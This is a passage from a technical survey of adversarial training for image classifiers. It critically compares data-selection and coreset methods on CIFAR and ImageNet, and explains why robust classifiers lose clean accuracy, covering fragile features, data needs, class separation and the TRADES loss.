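*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses the network's current state to choose a quarter of each batch, rather than fixing the subset beforehand. Its margin rule picks images with probability proportional to $1/|\text{margin}|$, which favors those near the decision boundary. Its gradient rule picks images with probability proportional to how well their gradients match the batch average, and never picks one whose gradient points against it. Both rules pick uniformly at random for the first two epochs, when margins mean little.

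They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 40-step PGD. The margin rule reached 40.25%, ahead of full PGD training at 38.02%. Gradient matching reached 32.19% and random selection 30.23%. By these results, proximity to the boundary matters a great deal, contrary to what Losch and colleagues concluded.

The margin rule saved little time. It took 198.53 minutes and full training took 255.62, so it was 1.3 times as fast, although Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. Their loss includes the clean version of every image as well as the attacked ones, which brings the total to about 9.75 forward passes per batch. That is 42% of the computation of full training, but the measured time was 78% of full training's.

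### Local stability and AGAT

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that loss, entropy and margin describe a network's behavior only at the image itself, and that its outputs may change sharply for nearby inputs. Their method, AGAT, makes one altered copy of each image using random flips, shifts, changes of shape and erased patches. It then computes the local stability score from the table above and attacks the images with the highest values.

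Gupta and Narayan tried a cruder version of this idea a few years earlier in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023). They added random noise and grid lines to each image and attacked only the images whose predicted class changed. They reported cutting training time on CIFAR-10 by about half with little loss of robust accuracy. However, they trained with FGSM and gave no results under PGD or AutoAttack, so they could have missed catastrophic overfitting.

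Asante and colleagues support their score with two theorems, but neither proves that the score finds the vulnerable images. One shows that the logits can change steeply around an image with a large margin and a small loss. The proof uses a classifier whose margin at the image is $A$ and falls at rate $n$ in one direction, where both can be arbitrarily large. The decision boundary then lies at distance $A/n$. If that distance exceeds the budget, the image is safe however steep the slope. The two-pixel classifier (3, −2) has the same slope everywhere, so local stability cannot separate the picture that an 8/255 attack flips from the one it barely affects, but margin can.

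The other theorem shows that the score never exceeds the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of the image that contains the altered copy. A flip or an erased patch changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so this neighbourhood is much larger than the one an attacker can use.

Asante and colleagues tested AGAT on PreActResNet-18 over three runs, attacking 20% of each batch in training and using 50-step PGD for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, AGAT reached 38.49% robust accuracy in 16 minutes, while full PGD training reached 36.09% in 19 minutes. On CIFAR-100, AGAT reached 18.27% in 16 minutes, while full PGD training reached 14.21% in 37 minutes. AGAT's clean accuracy was also higher, by half a point on CIFAR-10 and four points on CIFAR-100.

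The same experiments show that a selection rule can take more time than it saves. The margin rule of Ye and colleagues took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, more than five times as long as attacking every image. The rule's single forward pass per batch cannot explain the slowdown, so the implementation is probably at fault. Informed Data Selection, a 2022 method, took 24 minutes because it attacks the whole batch before ranking the images by loss, so it can save time only on the weight update.

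### Weak baselines

Both claims to beat full adversarial training rest on weak baselines. AGAT's baseline reached 36.09% under 50-step PGD. In *SORA*'s experiments, ten-step PGD training gave the same network, PreActResNet-18, 46.15% under AutoAttack, which is a harder test. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained that network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM, which takes less computation, and still reached 44.59% under AutoAttack, six points above AGAT's own 38.49%.

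The result of ordinary training in the AGAT experiments also suggests a short training run. Clean accuracy was 83.46%, while the same network reached 91% for Kaufmann and colleagues. A model that far below its usual accuracy has probably not finished training. Asante and colleagues don't state the number of epochs or the learning-rate schedule, but they examine their scores at epochs 8, 12 and 16. Their full PGD run took about a sixth of the time that Pan and Yao needed for 100 epochs, though on different hardware. A run of a few dozen epochs or fewer would fit all of this.

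The running times are also odd. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all the same size, and AGAT took 16 minutes on each. But full training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100, and ordinary training took 3 and 8. By the pass count, AGAT at 20% needs about 9 forward passes per batch, including two for scoring, which is 39% of the computation of full training. Its measured running time was close to that on CIFAR-100, at 44% of full training's, but was 86% on CIFAR-10. One explanation is that the CIFAR-10 baselines ran for about half as many epochs as AGAT, which would also have lowered their accuracy.

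Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report results only for 40-step PGD, and Asante and colleagues report only 50-step PGD. In the 2025 experiments, an ordinarily trained network still classified 11.55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the one in the AGAT experiments fell to 0.00% at the same budget. The 40-step attack may therefore have been weaker than its step count suggests. If so, every robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

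AGAT's lead over full training would probably disappear if the baseline were trained at full length and both were tested with AutoAttack. When Losch and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and tested with AutoAttack, attacking only half the images lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and attacking fewer lowered it further. A short schedule plausibly favours selective training because a network learns faster from mostly clean images, an advantage that would shrink over a longer run. AGAT's lead over random selection is more likely to hold, because both trained on the same share of attacked images and the gap of 6.5 points is large.

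### Discarding the other images

Selective training keeps every image in the training set. Data pruning and coreset methods drop the unselected images, which also saves their share of the weight update. A coreset is a small subset, often with a weight for each member, used in place of the whole dataset. Keeping a fifth of the data takes the equivalent of 4.6 forward passes for each original batch, instead of 7 with selective training.

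Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for the subset $S$ and weights $\gamma$ that best reproduce the gradient of the full dataset $V$:

$$\min_{S,\gamma}\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\, g_j\Big\rVert$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the attacked version of image $i$. For convex losses, they prove that the gap to the best possible solution is at most the sum of a term that shrinks with training time and a multiple of the average error in this approximation. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works for them.

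Finding the best subset of images exactly is intractable, and even an approximate search requires attacking the entire training set. The method therefore selects a new subset only every several epochs, compares gradients only at the network's last layer, picks whole batches instead of single images, and begins with a few epochs on all the data.

On ResNet-18 with half of CIFAR-10, this took 148 minutes instead of 293 and reached 45.23% robust accuracy, against 41.39% for full training. On WideResNet-28-10, full training was more accurate, at 45.49% against 42.16%. When Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of epochs on this larger network, full training improved to 48.86% and took 1,024 minutes instead of 2,713, while training on the coreset reached 48.98% in 523 minutes. Robust accuracy often falls late in long adversarial training, so a baseline can be trained for too many epochs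 as well as too few.

They also tried keeping the unselected half as clean images, which turns the method into selective training. Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 80.67% to 84.31%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.23% to 40.05%. The choice between discarding images and keeping them clean therefore depends partly on which kind of accuracy matters more.

Training on small subsets clearly lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used gradient matching to select 30% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss for 100 epochs. Training was three times as fast as on the full dataset, but robust accuracy fell from 49.06% to 42.19%. Doubling the number of epochs narrowed the gap. Accuracy with the full dataset fell to 47.53%, while accuracy with the subset, which gives the network fewer updates per epoch, rose to 43.63%.

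*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces EasyCore, a method that keeps only the easiest images for adversarial training. It scores each image by the length of the loss gradient with respect to its pixels, averaged over an ordinary training run, and selects the images with the lowest scores. These are typical pictures that the network learns quickly. The researchers argue that hard images force the decision boundary to bend around them, which leaves nearby easy images more exposed. In a test with two-dimensional points, a network trained on only the easiest 60% learned a smoother boundary.

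This seems to contradict Losch and colleagues, who found that attacking the easiest images works worst. But their experiment keeps the hard images in the training set as clean pictures, while this one removes them. Easy images may therefore be worth keeping even if they are poor choices for an attack.

### Rules against random selection

Choosing images at random requires no scoring, so a scoring rule is useful only if it beats random choice by enough to justify the extra computation. These CIFAR-10 results compare the two when each selects the same share of images. The networks are ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, and the accuracy columns give robust accuracy in percent.

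| Rule | Source | Share attacked | Other images | Rule | Random | All images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Ye and colleagues | 25% | Clean | 40.25 | 30.23 | 38.02 | PGD-40 |
| Gradient match | Ye and colleagues | 25% | Clean | 32.19 | 30.23 | 38.02 | PGD-40 |
| Margin, rerun | Asante and colleagues | 20% | Clean | 31.92 | 31.95 | 36.09 | PGD-50 |
| Local stability (AGAT) | Asante and colleagues | 20% | Clean | 38.49 | 31.95 | 36.09 | PGD-50 |
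| Drop highest and lowest loss | Kaufmann and colleagues | 80% | Discarded | 37.84 | 39.63 | 44.59 | AutoAttack |
| Keep easiest (EasyCore) | Ramesh and colleagues | 60% | Discarded | 48.01 | 46.27 | – | PGD-20 |

The margin rule's ten-point lead disappeared when a second team tested it. The second team used a slightly different network and possibly a different schedule, but a rule whose benefit depends on such details is hard to recommend. No independent team has rerun AGAT yet to check its lead.

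Loss-based pruning did worse than random pruning. Kaufmann and colleagues removed equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss images once, at the third epoch, and averaged 30 runs per setting. When they removed 60% of the data instead of 20%, loss-based pruning scored 25.32% and random pruning 33.54%. Most of the damage came from losing the low-loss images, which fits EasyCore's approach of favoring easy images. On MNIST, loss-based pruning looked better than random pruning, but the standard deviations were around seven to ten points.

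EasyCore's lead over random selection is more consistent and grows as the subset shrinks or the dataset gets harder. It was 4.6 points with 5% of CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points with 20% of CIFAR-100. But with 40% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, random selection was ahead by 1.1 points. Ramesh and colleagues did not use AutoAttack in any of these comparisons.

The evidence on adversarial coresets conflicts. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that gradient matching beat random selection at every subset size they tried. Ramesh and colleagues tested a related version on 60% of CIFAR-100 without the warm start (initial epochs on all the data), and it reached 17.51%, against 22.40% for random selection. Much of the benefit of gradient matching may therefore come from the warm start.

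A less drastic option than skipping some images is to vary the computation spent on each one. Bullet-Train (2021) sorts images into those the network already gets wrong, those it gets wrong only under attack, and those that withstand a weak attack, and spends a different amount of computation on each group. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it trained 2.16 times as fast as full TRADES. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.93%, 1.1 points lower than with full TRADES, but clean accuracy rose from 82.73% to 84.60%.

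## Why robust classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training also produces classifiers that make more mistakes on images nobody has altered. The size of this loss depends on the comparison.

### The size of the loss

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of networks trained without attacks. The comparison uses several reference points:

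- The best reference is the top score on a public leaderboard for ordinary classification, which is 99.50% on CIFAR-10.
- The matched reference is the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one.
- The proxy-matched reference fills in where nobody has published that figure. It is the accuracy of a similar architecture, so WideResNet-40-8 (95.34%) stands in for the larger WideResNet-70-16.

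The table gives mean clean accuracy in percent and mean gaps in percentage points. The third column includes proxy matches, but the fourth does not.

| Benchmark | Robust models' clean accuracy | Gap to matched network | Exact matches only | Gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.49 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.79 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
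| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.61 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.12 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The gap to the best model matters to someone who could deploy any classifier and is deciding whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the leaderboard's top entries use stronger architectures. Architecture accounts for about 4.4 of the 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and about half of the gap on ImageNet.

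The matched gap is a better estimate of the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than its proxy, so an ordinarily trained version would probably score above 95.34%, which would make the true gap wider. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also trained on extra data, which gives them an advantage over references that did not. On CIFAR-100 the exact matches give a smaller gap, but there are only ten.

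The accuracy that robust classifiers lose on ordinary images has shrunk. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 average 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024, the newest on the leaderboard, average 91.42%. Proposed explanations for the remaining loss include the features that classifiers use, the amount of training data, the training method and the size of the allowed perturbations.

### Useful but fragile features

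Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate are also easy for an attacker to reverse. Their model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the label.

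Suppose an image has 10,000 independent, normally distributed weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label (+1 or -1) and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Classifying by the sign of the average therefore gives 99.87% clean accuracy.

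An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 moves every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. Their average now centres on −0.03, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot make +1 negative.

No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. In clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of cases, and a classifier has to follow the weak ones to get those cases right. Under attack, they disagree in 95% of cases, and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum possible robust accuracy by 0.95/0.05 = 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy,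 and 99% allows at most 19%.

More training data would not remove the limit, which holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But at budgets below about 0.0136, the average of the weak features stays more than 95% accurate even under attack, so the strong feature has no advantage.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

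The evidence for deep networks is less direct. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the ordinary network correctly classified 7,948 images that the robust one got wrong, while the reverse was true of 1,812 images, so the robust network's accuracy was 12.3 points lower.

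They then used a robust network with a smaller $\ell_2$ budget to find 5,002 images that only the ordinary network classified correctly, and filtered out the fine detail. The ordinary network's accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 23.7%. On images that both networks had classified correctly, its accuracy was still 85.1% with a somewhat weaker filter. The weaker filter also corrected 31.8% of its errors on images that only the robust network had classified correctly, which shows that fine detail sometimes misled it.

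These figures fit the fragile-features account, but the way the images were chosen exaggerates them. In each group, one network starts at 100% accuracy and the other at 0%, so any change in accuracy narrows the gap. Any two networks disagree on some borderline images, and almost any edit will change some of those answers. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group that only the robust network got right, but others replaced them, so the group stayed nearly the same size. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the disagreement is chance.

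Clean accuracy from fragile features may also be less useful outside the benchmark. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that suppressing these features in medical image datasets lowers accuracy on test images like those in training. On data that differ from the training set, however, the same features hurt performance, and robust features held up much better.

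### Too little data

A classifier may also fail because its training set is too small for the harder task. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of $d$-dimensional points scattered randomly around opposite centres, $+\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ has a magnitude of about 1, while the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scatter is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, which is well above 1 for large $d$.

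One training example is enough for ordinary classification. Multiplying the example by its label gives a set of weights, each equal to a correct value of about 1 plus a larger random error. On a new clean point, the correct parts add up and the errors mostly cancel, so the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

An attacker gains from every weight, including those that are mostly error, because the attack lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is roughly $0.8\sigma d$, while the score the attacker has to overcome is about $d$. The attack therefore succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds roughly $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the errors by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so resisting the attack takes about

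$$n \approx \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, apart from a factor of $\log d$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. For ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels it is about 388.

This theorem concerns robust accuracy, though, and clean accuracy in its theoretical model is high throughout. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) addresses the loss of clean accuracy by showing that extra training data can make a model worse even when every label is correct.

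Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + 2x_3$ and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with $y=2$. Many rules fit this point, and a learner that chooses the smallest weights gets (0, 0, 2). If we add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1, which stands for a perturbed training image, the smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

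Whether this helps depends on the test data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 5, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. One more training point that determined the second weight would remove the error. Adversarial training could increase error in a similar way, by making a network fit the neighbourhood of each training image at the expense of the overall pattern.

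Raghunathan and colleagues found support for this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. Adding half a million unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary network, raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 from 87.3% to 91.8%.

### Separated classes and imperfect training

If images of different classes were too close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. This conflict arises only if two such images are less than twice the budget apart, because the permitted changes around them then overlap. To check whether images are that close, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

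| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

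Yang and colleagues then proved that a suitable classifier exists whenever the classes lie at least $2r$ apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances give an $r$ of about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

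They concluded from this that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The proof assumes access to every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a sample. An unseen photograph of a cat may be far from every training image of a dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training image of a cat.

Distances between sampled images cannot rule out the fragile-features model either. In 50,000 samples from the version with 10,000 weak features, any two samples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is far more than 0.12, twice the attacker's budget, yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that model. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the model's classes overlap and that its budget is large relative to the distance between the class means. But measurements on a finite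 set of photographs cannot show whether the full classes of photographs overlap in the same way.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence against an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, its accuracy fell to 83.51% on clean images and 43.51% on attacked ones, while an ordinary network scored 93.81% on the clean ones. So the network could fit the training images robustly, but what it learned generalized poorly.

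Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap between training and test robust accuracy with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout cut the gap from 25.7 points to 6.5 and raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05%, still below the 96.66% that ordinary training with dropout reached. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

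A shortage of data would also produce a large gap between training and test accuracy, so these results do not show that the training method is the cause. *Robust Alignment* gives clearer evidence against the method. It found that changing the perturbation size for training images near the decision boundary altered clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness, so standard adversarial training was losing some clean accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. The loss function also matters. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) split robust error into errors on clean images and errors that only an attack causes, which led to the TRADES loss.

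Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the trade-off to the network's last layer. The usual layer scores each class by multiplying the image's features by a set of weights. An alternative picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest to the image's. Wang trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and found that a tiny perturbation ruined the usual version's accuracy, while the nearest-average version stayed accurate. Wang argues that multiplication reacts more strongly to small differences in features, which helps both the classifier tell classes apart and an attacker fool it.

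That argument relies on the change in a score relative to the score itself. When a score is near zero, the relative change can be large without changing the predicted class, so the measure is a doubtful guide to robustness. The experiment also used a gradient-based attack, so gradient masking may account for some of the apparent robustness.

### Budgets that change the true label

Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every permitted change to an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this assumption fails for MNIST at perturbation budgets then in use. Their automated attack slightly rotates and shifts digits from other classes to find the closest match to the original, then makes the original as similar to that match as the budget allows. They also edited some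 digits by hand.

Forty people labelled the resulting images, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the automated attack changed 21% of labels and hand editing changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

A classifier that ignores every change within such a budget gives wrong answers on these pictures. One model was mathematically proven to keep the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the edits had changed which label was correct. A better distance measure would be difficult to build, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

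This shows that a budget can be too large, but it explains little of the loss in clean accuracy. All the robust MNIST models in the study still agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Clean accuracy would suffer if images of different classes were within the permitted change of each other, but Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the standard datasets and found that nearly all images are farther than that from any image of another class.

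The known label changes in colour photographs also need larger budgets than the usual ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255, about three times the standard budget, that reliably misled people, and an ImageNet perturbation of 16/255, four times the standard budget, that made a cat look like a shower curtain. However, the CIFAR-10 example weakens the class-separation argument, because the classifier in that proof would keep its answer for changes up to 27/255, including some that lead people to a different answer. The measured distances between photographs therefore overstate how far apart the classes are.

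### Separating the explanations

The strong version of the fragile-features argument holds that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on real images. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that people are a counterexample, since they barely notice the perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use cues that people ignore. Human performance shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that a robust classifier can gain the last few points of accuracy that an ordinary one reaches.

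A weaker version of the claim is consistent with the accuracy loss coming from too little data. Robust cues may exist but take more examples to learn, so a network trained on 50,000 images learns the fragile ones first. Adversarial training then stops the network from relying on fragile cues before it has learned enough robust ones to replace them.

The loss should persist with larger training sets if the strong version is right and disappear if the weak one is. Experiments seem to disagree. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but fell behind ordinary training as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more data.

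Both results can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and colleagues, also from 2020, in which the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero if the perturbations are small. If the perturbations are large enough to change the true label, the gap remains even with unlimited data. A curve that stops at 50,000 images therefore cannot show whether the gap eventually closes.

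The type of training data matters as well as the amount. Lee and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

The matched gap is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, as on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. A data shortage could explain this, but so could fragile features, because telling 100 classes apart probably relies more on fine detail.

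Recent theory supports the view that the loss of accuracy can be small in principle. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies problems with two classes and classifiers of unlimited flexibility. It proves that the distance between the decision boundaries of the best robust classifier and the most accurate one is at most proportional to $\epsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if that boundary has corners. The conflict between robustness and accuracy that earlier work proved for linear classifiers may therefore arise because those classifiers are so simple.

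For images the guarantee is weak, because the constant in front of $\epsilon$ can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions $d$. The theorem also requires that the probability of each class changes steadily across the boundary, which nobody can check for photographs. With a finite training set, the proof needs more than $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a number with more than 6,900 digits. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so a network should need many fewer examples, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

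## Loss functions and combined models that recover accuracy

Standard adversarial training updates a network only on attacked images, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Researchers have tried to recover some of that accuracy by changing the loss, or by combining a robust network with an ordinary one without changing the training.

### Splitting robust error in two

TRADES, the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the two ways a classifier can fail under attack. It may misclassify the clean image already, or it may classify the clean image correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. No image falls into both groups, so the two rates add up:

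$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues has a robust error of 56.49%, the sum of a 16.49% natural error and a 40.00% boundary error.

Both rates count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. With two classes, a network can output a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The clean prediction is wrong when $f(x)y$ is negative, and an attack changes the prediction when $f(x)f(x')$ is negative. Let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as its input grows, stays positive and is at least 1 for negative inputs, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-t})$. Putting $\phi$ in place of each count gives an upper bound on the robust error for any positive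 $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues proved a sharper version and showed that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every dataset. For networks that distinguished 1s from 3s on MNIST, the two sides of their inequality differed by less than 0.007.

For many classes, the usual form of the loss is

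$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's set of class probabilities and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. The first term trains for clean accuracy and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

The attack also changes, and now searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, regardless of the label. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start with a little random noise added to the image. Because the second term of the loss ignores the label, it also works on unlabelled images.

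### How β shifts the balance

Suppose a network scores an image by adding a robust cue, worth 1, and a fragile cue, worth $w$, that an attacker can reverse. The clean score is $1+w$ and the attacked score is $1-w$. A positive score means the right class, and the logistic function turns scores into probabilities. Minimising the TRADES loss over $w$ gives these results:

| β | Best $w$ | Probability of correct class, clean | Probability of correct class, attacked |
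|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 92.4% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 78.5% | 66.9% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 74.2% | 72.0% |

At 0.1, the network relies mostly on the fragile cue and the attack succeeds. At 6, it barely uses that cue, so it classifies the clean image with less confidence.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacking it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Seven of the ten are shown here, in percent:

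| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy worsens as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β over the full range lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

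Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES beat standard adversarial training. On WideResNet-34-10, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%.

Those figures come from 20-step PGD, and newer ones from AutoAttack are less favourable to TRADES. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) trained ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, and averaged three runs. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 0.88 points higher robust accuracy but 3.25 points lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it was lower on both.

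### Margins wider than the budget

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary 20/255 away from an image, into space where images of other classes lie, although a margin beyond 8/255 does not improve accuracy in a test at 8/255. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin needlessly along some adversarial directions and that this hurts clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same widening and uses a teacher network to keep the boundary at a moderate distance.

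Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add a third term to the TRADES loss, for "helper" examples. They make each helper by doubling an adversarial perturbation, which takes the image outside the budget, and label it with the class that an ordinary network assigns to the image with the original perturbation. This label is usually wrong for the clean image, because the attack usually fools the ordinary network. The network in training therefore has to keep its answer at 8/255 and change it by 16/255, which stops the decision boundary from moving further out. They report notably better clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

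### Letting predictions vary inside the budget

Robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same under attack. TRADES is stricter, since its second term reaches zero only if every class probability stays the same. *Robust Alignment* similarly distinguishes a constant prediction from a constant internal response.

Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robust error causes part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. It uses the same target for every point in an image's neighbourhood, although a perturbed image of a cat may be slightly less typical of cats. If the target at each point is instead the true class probabilities there, the same classifier is optimal for both robustness and accuracy. Nobody knows those probabilities for photographs, so a practical loss can only approximate this target.

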